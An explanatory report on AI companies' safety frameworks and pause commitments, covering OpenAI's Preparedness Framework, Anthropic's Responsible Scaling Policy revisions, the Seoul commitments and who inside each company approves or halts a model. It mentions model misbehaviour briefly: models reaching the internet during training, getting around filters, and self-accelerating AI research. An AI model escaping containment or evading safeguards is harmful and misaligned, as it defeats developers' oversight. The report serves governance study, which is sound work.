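# How AI companies' safety frameworks and pause commitments are enforced

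## What safety frameworks promise and who runs an AI company

A safety framework is a document that sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, such as a biological attack or a wave of automated hacking, and what the developer will do when it finds them. A developer here is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, which is a promise to halt or delay a model's training, internal use or release under stated conditions. Most of these documents began as voluntary policies. How much they constrain a company depends on what they commit it to and on who inside the company can act on them or set them aside.

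METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023 and has tracked the results since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters, monitoring and protection against theft. All twelve also say they may update their policies. Only nine gave conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. The Canadian developer Cohere gave neither. These counts date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

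### One model, from test result to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its procedure in enough detail to follow an imaginary model through it.

Before a model exists, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does this for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them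 without human help.

Suppose the imaginary model is nearly ready. Staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI has fixed in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a capability threshold. The model exceeds the score for cybersecurity, so staff send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group weighs all the evidence, not just the score, and can ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts, before it decides. Suppose it decides that the model has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity.

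The staff must now write a Safeguards Report, in which they list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. Against malicious users, they might rely on refusals, monitoring or a restricted customer list. Against a model that causes harm on its own, they might show that it reliably follows instructions or has no access to the systems it would need. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

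If the group had settled on Critical, OpenAI would also have needed safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough at that level, and the framework required it to "halt further development" until it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that August.

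Much of this procedure depends on judgement. OpenAI sets numerical scores for the automated tests, but it says it decides holistically whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider could in principle check whether the company wrote both reports, but it would be much harder to check whether it reached the right answer.

### What a pause can stop

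"Pausing a model" can mean stopping its training, its internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) or its public release. It helps to distinguish between these because a company can stop one and continue the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, makes a similar distinction, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use.

A pause on release is the easiest kind for outsiders to see. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause keeps new models from the general public but does not, by itself, stop staff from using them or training their successors.

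Internal deployment matters because a developer's own staff may give a model access to code, computers and research that no customer could reach. In 2025, OpenAI partly accounted for this by requiring safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment if the model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. The corresponding table for biology requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment.

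Stopping training is the earliest kind of pause, since it halts the process that gives a model its abilities. The case for being able to do this has grown stronger. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A promise about release comes too late if a model can do damage while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for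 a given use, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. A training pause also leaves a gap, because finished models can stay in service throughout.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) put the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI (2025) dates its first Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels.

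On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others agreed to publish theirs before the next summit, in France.

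*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company that signed it to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company would continue developing and deploying a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. If no measures could keep the risk below them, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

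That last promise is strong on its face, since sixteen companies agreed to give up a model, including its development, if they could not make it safe enough, but the same text calls the commitments voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with possible input from governments, and assesses its own models. The text contains no penalty. It also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, and this applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise to stop. A signatory that rewrites its framework and publicly explains why can therefore at least argue that it has kept its word.

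Even the duty to publish had mixed results. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of these had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

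### Who has authority over whom

Like the advisory group in the imaginary case, safety staff can usually recommend but not decide. They run the tests and know the most about the model, but the chief executive and other senior executives decide what to train and release. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the board, voting by the number of shares they hold. Anthropic has given power over board seats to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI has given it to the OpenAI Foundation, both of which have a public mission.

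Directors' use of their power is limited by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, OpenAI and most large American companies, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that meets both, so even the directors of an ordinary company could probably defend a pause as good for the company's long-term value. A pause is harder to defend when it would plainly cost stockholders money and the benefit would go to everyone else.

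The public benefit corporation is meant to address roughly that problem. It is a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its founding certificate, and Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both take this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. A board that delays a profitable model for safety is then making the kind of tradeoff the statute expressly provides for.

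It is much less clear that the statute could ever force a board to delay a release. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty on account of the public benefit, so the beneficiaries have nothing to enforce. A director meets the fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions to release a popular product would fail that test. A failure to balance also doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest and the certificate of incorporation doesn't provide otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

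Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company trades on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock between them. Once it was listed, a moderately wealthy investor could qualify alone. Either way, only investors can sue, and they stand to gain from a release. Someone who fears harm from a model but owns no shares has no claim under these provisions. Such a person may not even see the company's report on its public benefit, since the statute requires one only every two years and only to stockholders.

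### Four senses of "binding"

People who argue over whether a pause commitment is binding often mean different things by the word. It has at least four senses here.

A commitment has *legal force* if a court or regulator can compel the company to keep it or penalise the company for breaking it. The Seoul commitments have no legal force of their own, but California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The state can then hold a company to its framework, though the company still writes it. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address its obligations in California and the European Union, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework may not carry the same legal weight.

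A commitment can also be a *duty under company rules*. Employees have to follow it, and someone inside the company is responsible for noticing when they don't. Anthropic has a policy for staff to report violations of its framework, with protection against retaliation, and OpenAI undertakes to investigate such reports. These rules have some effect. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small breaches, including a round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows that a company rule binds staff only until the people with authority over the rule change it. Anthropic's framework, which the company calls voluntary, had reached its ninth version, numbered 3.4, by July 2026.

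A public promise puts a company's *reputation at risk* if breaking it would lose the company the trust of customers, employees, regulators or investors. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's original pause commitment worked this way, because deploying a model without adequate protections would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly a response from regulators. They also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. These views are consistent, since a company may accept damage to its reputation if it expects to lose more by falling behind its rivals. The damage also depends on outsiders finding out about the breach and having understood the promise the same way the company did.

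The remaining sense is a *technical or procedural barrier*, which physically or administratively prevents the forbidden act. OpenAI now trains its frontier models in environments with no live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A release system that requires a named person's approval is a procedural barrier. Barriers take effect at the moment of action, without waiting for a lawsuit or a scandal, and work even when people are in a hurry or have forgotten the policy, but they do little to stop anyone with the authority to order their removal.

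## How the wording of a pause commitment determines what it binds

How much a pause commitment binds a company depends on what triggers it, who judges whether a model has met the trigger, what has to stop, what exceptions apply, and who may change the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful example because Anthropic publishes the old versions beside the current one and replaced the policy's central promise in February 2026.

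### Where discretion enters

A developer can make a trigger precise by naming the tests and scores in advance, which is roughly how Anthropic's first policy worked in 2023. In October 2024 the company replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that each model was still far enough from the relevant capability threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that fixed tests can miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious. The newer rule is stricter in one way, since staff must make a positive case before treating a model as below the threshold. But outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument, and the same update replaced a specific sixfold safety buffer with more general wording.

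Even people with full access can find it hard to tell whether a model has met a trigger. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and reports that in such cases it put the stricter safeguards in place anyway. This was cautious, but a company under more commercial pressure could have concluded from the same evidence that its model hadn't met the trigger.

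Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the thresholds in its policy, which apply "if we determine" or "if we conclude" that it has. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, also makes the judgement calls about how to interpret it.

A developer can also keep a trigger but weaken what follows from it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, stricter safeguards would have applied automatically to a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. The October 2024 version turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for the stricter safeguards. It may well have been right, but anyone who remembered only the list of dangerous abilities would have missed the change.

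Companies often write exceptions into the definition of an adequate safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which deal mainly with chemical and biological weapons. In the same month that it had to start meeting the ASL-3 security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders whom a state had compromised. The previous text had explicitly excluded only people who were both. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that at this level the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway.

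Anthropic can also amend its policy. Under the current text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. The procedure has no notice period and gives the trustees no veto. It also does not stop the company from amending a threshold shortly before a model would reach it.

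OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves discretion in somewhat different places. Its cybersecurity triggers describe recognisable acts, which leaves less room for argument about what they mean. But the halt at the Critical level was to last until OpenAI itself had specified adequate safeguards, so the company controlled its length. OpenAI was also already rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level, so it could revise the halt clause at about the time the clause first mattered.

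Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the same general kind of trigger. Anthropic describes both rivals' frameworks as broadly similar to its own original framework, which it built on "if-then" commitments, under which a developer adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic has since moved further from such commitments than either rival.

### Anthropic's promise before and after version 3.0

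Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. This wording covers training as well as release. Anthropic later said it had made the commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

Anthropic's promise to stop if it couldn't meet its safety standards was weaker than it sounds at the levels where it would have mattered most, because by 2025 it had yet to write most of the standards for those levels. It had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models. It had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025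 on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has two columns beside each capability threshold. One contains Anthropic's plans as a company, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which set out what Anthropic thinks it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

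What Anthropic recommends for AI developers can differ greatly from what it plans for itself, as with the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that a developer be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the model's restrictions or steal it. This would probably require security at about "SL4", the second-highest of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, along with policy recommendations for detecting such threats early. Under its old policy, a model's lack of the required safeguards was a reason to stop. Anthropic has now committed to discussing any such shortfall in a Risk Report, which it publishes periodically to assess its models' risks and whether they are justified.

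The company's plans draw heavily on another new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will openly grade itself. It will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. The table lists the plans under the words "We will", but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds nothing to them. An item from the roadmap is therefore no more binding in the table than it is in the roadmap.

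Soft goals can still produce results. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic gave itself only moderate odds of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those of bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the test and graded the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside assessment would be.

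Version 3.0 also contains firmer promises, mostly about reporting and review. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. It also promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0 no longer includes a general promise to stop when Anthropic's safeguards fall behind, and the company will delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

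Anthropic amended the new text four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even outside those situations. The addition usefully signals that a pause remains possible, but a company can strongly consider a pause and then decide against it without breaking its word. Version 3.2, later the same month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers.

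In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it raises the required ability. A model must now be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists throughout the design and deployment of a weapon. It is hard to say whether a given model would cross the new threshold sooner or later than the old one, and an outsider would need both the test results and considerable knowledge of biology to judge.

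Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Among other changes, it reduced the group of employees entitled to read fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said it did this because some information important to the risk assessment is too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing company. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

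### The charge of a broken promise

Critics of version 3.0 said Anthropic had broken a promise, because employees had described the policy as binding. The company's own documents give this some support. As late as October 2024, when it loosened several requirements, Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that Anthropic might change the details but would keep its promise to stop.

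Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and gives three reasons for changing this part. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act when a model approached one. American politics had shifted from safety rules towards competitiveness. The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites RAND's assessment that RAND's own top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

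These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. The total risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If a careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

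Anthropic had foreseen much of the problem, which weakens this defence. By its own account, it recognised when it wrote the first policy that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by the time they were needed, governments would have seen the danger and would help. A promise to stop unless the safeguards are ready is meant for the case where they are not, so the fact that they may be out of reach is a poor reason to withdraw it. The change in politics and the ambiguity of the tests are better reasons, because they were harder to predict in 2023.

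Anthropic could have avoided openly rewriting its policy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, because the open rewrite at least let everyone see that the promise had gone, whereas a loose definition of ASL-4 would have kept the promise's wording without constraining the company.

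Whether Anthropic "broke" its promise or withdrew it may matter less than who had relied on it. Breaking it in the plainest sense would have meant training or deploying a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and the critics' charge doesn't depend on Anthropic having done that. The company changed the terms before they became hard to meet. But people can rely on a promise before it has to be kept. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. If for some of them that practice was the pause commitment, they have a reasonable complaint even if the company never violated the text.

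If Williams and Freund of GovAI are right that Anthropic would probably never have paused, its February 2026 policy change removed a useful source of pressure but did not prevent an actual pause. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, because staff treated those safeguards as a requirement for launching a model.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

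The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that all the other dangers in the policy could develop very quickly. Anthropic rewrote it twice between February and July 2026 and announced in November that it had met the threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives, which version 3.4 keeps in a modified form. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second alternative, the company must observe or expect double the normal rate of progress. It must also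 be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as achieving in one year what would normally take two. In its example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together give a 9-fold yearly gain in what the policy calls effective scale. Two years at that pace bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold gain. In general, if the normal yearly gain is *g*, the doubled rate gives a yearly gain of *g*². In this example, the time it takes for effective scale to double falls from just under four months to just under two.

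This is a demanding standard, particularly if automation improves only the algorithms. If computing power still grows 3-fold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total (3 × 27), which means making three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns against confusing the standard with a doubling of researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

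Much of the discretion comes from the word "normal". Version 3.0 used a fixed historical period, which outsiders could at least try to measure. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Nobody can observe that rate, so it has to be estimated, and Anthropic has the best data. Version 3.4 kept this comparison and added a requirement that progress be double the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

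The extra comparison in version 3.4 can change whether progress counts as doubled. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the normal yearly gain from 9-fold to 4-fold, but AI researchers raise it to 16-fold. Since 16 is 4 × 4, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, which is the doubling required by version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires double the rate of the earlier 9-fold years, which would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so 16-fold is far too low.

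Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If overall progress is steady or slowing, there is a good argument that the trend will continue. This fits the danger Anthropic has in mind, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach when the company was already close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

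Four months after adopting the narrower wording, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

### What the policy required after the crossing

Anthropic made the declaration in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November as part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the amendment with the earlier versions. On 2 November, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it wrote that it had determined it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It added that the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models, and removed a line stating that it had designated none of those models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's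 newsroom or on its policy page.

The day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. Version 3.0 was worded in terms of what "a model" could do, which would have left less room for a finding about the company's general pace.

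Letting expectations count is probably good for safety, because by the time a trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is finished, and safeguards that require proof will arrive late. But it leaves outsiders less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause anything. Its own column in the table contains a programme of work instead:

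- ambitious research projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers
- complete records of critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of the models' behaviour and inclinations, including tests of whether the company's auditing methods work
- internal testing of its filters that outperforms the bug bounty programme
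- Risk Reports on the progress of all this, with external review

Anthropic had already declared its goal on testing its filters complete in October, at least for chemical and biological weapons. It recommends much more in the industry column. For example, it says a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic writes only that it broadly expects to lead the industry and can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

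External review, meaning a published assessment by an outside body that has seen non-public material, is the closest thing to a hard consequence. Anthropic must commission one whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. But it defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November it said that its newest model fell short of the threshold, and the next day it concluded that its overall progress had reached it. Under a literal reading of the definition, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and would not yet have to commission a review.

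Anthropic may well read its policy more broadly than this. The programme of work refers to external review without mentioning individual models, and the company says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications" and will report further. Under the policy's schedule, the Risk Report after August's is due by February 2027. In that report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold, whether it meets its own industry recommendations, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

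Meanwhile the company delayed training when its policy did not require it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. The old promise covered a similar situation, in which safeguards need time to catch up with a model, but this time Anthropic had no general duty to delay.

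It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this experimental rule as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI.

These measures suggest that a company may slow down even when no rule forces it to. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on the company's own belief and specifies no test, deadline or outside judge. He describes the recent measures as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic does so, it can shorten or drop the waiting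 period without amending the policy.

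## Who inside the company approves or stops a model

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A decision that relies this much on judgement depends heavily on who makes it, what evidence they see and who can overrule them.

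### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic makes its main risk decisions through its Risk Reports. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response, but the decision-makers also receive the criticism, so an objection can reach them even if the drafters reject it.

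Anthropic writes that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether the risk assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ordinarily, neither body has to approve anything, and both learn of the decision only after it is made.

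This sequence does not prevent Anthropic from releasing new models in the months between Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis. For a model that only staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The next Risk Report must then discuss whether the decision to deploy that model internally still appears reasonable, though staff may have been using it for months by then.

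The Responsible Scaling Officer is the main internal check on models released between reports, with duties that include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy which decisions count as relevant, or require them to go through the same round of drafting and criticism as the reports.

The officer helps propose changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure the work it requires gets enough resources, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of possible violations. There is a practical reason to combine these roles, since whoever approves a model should know the policy well. But it means that one person helps write the rules, decides what they mean, applies them to models and hears complaints about breaches.

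Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, whom the officer reports to, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A Risk Report goes to both of them for approval, which probably means either can block it, but the text could also mean that the chief executive has the final decision.

### When the board and the trust must also approve

The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves if a marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little risk because other developers' models pose similar risks. It deserves extra scrutiny because a company can use it to justify going ahead with a model it considers dangerous. Every developer can make the same argument at once, and executives under commercial pressure have a reason to find it convincing.

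Suppose Anthropic's staff conclude that a new model could help a competent group build a biological weapon, and that the company's filters would stop most attempts but not all. If they argue that the remaining risk is small in absolute terms, the chief executive and the officer can approve the report by themselves. If they argue mainly that two rivals already sell equally capable models with weaker filters, the board and the trust must also approve it. Many real reports would probably make both arguments, and someone would then have to decide whether the comparison with rivals played a major role or only supported a case that was already strong enough.

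Anthropic names nobody to make that decision. In practice it would probably fall to the staff who draft the report and then to the chief executive and the officer, whose authority the exception is supposed to limit. They could avoid the exception, even in good faith, by giving more weight to the argument about absolute risk. A stricter test might be whether the report would still justify going ahead without its comparisons with other developers.

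The policy handles a similar question about redactions better. The need for an external review can depend on whether Anthropic has "significantly redacted" a Risk Report. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that judgement, and the wording suggests that one of them is enough. Anthropic could have written the marginal risk exception the same way. As it stands, the directors and trustees receive every approved report, so they could object afterwards that they should have had a vote. But the policy gives them no explicit power to reclassify the report, and the company may already have acted on it by then.

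A weaker requirement applies when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and justifies going ahead at least "partly" on marginal grounds. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Such a report could go without approval from the board and the trust if the marginal argument was not a major part of the justification.

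Williams and Freund, who analysed version 3.0, say the approval rule itself covers decisions "partly based" on a marginal risk assessment. Anthropic's changelog mentions no later change to the rule, so they may have read it more broadly than the company does. On their reading, the board and the trust would vote whenever the extra analysis was done.

### OpenAI's advisers, vetoes and reviews

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more explicitly, since its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, leadership makes the "final decisions". Leadership ultimately means the chief executive, who can therefore release a model that the group wanted to hold back. The group's advice still has some influence, because executives who reject a written warning know that the board's Safety and Security Committee may ask them why.

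OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines set a stronger rule for training, though the company was still putting them into practice when it published them. They call for safety documentation before a run of reinforcement learning, and *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes who checks it. After the training team writes the documentation, another staff member looks for holes in the team's argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The documentation then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

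Leadership can release a model over the advisory group's objections, but the head of safety can veto a training run even if no one else objects. The dissent report should also help, because it makes finding fault someone's job, so criticism no longer depends on volunteers willing to annoy their colleagues.

OpenAI also wants to hold the senior leader in charge of a run accountable, in performance reviews, for the run's safety documentation and the response to any incident. This gives the leader a personal reason to take the documentation seriously, but the strength of that reason depends on how much OpenAI rewards them for finishing the run quickly.

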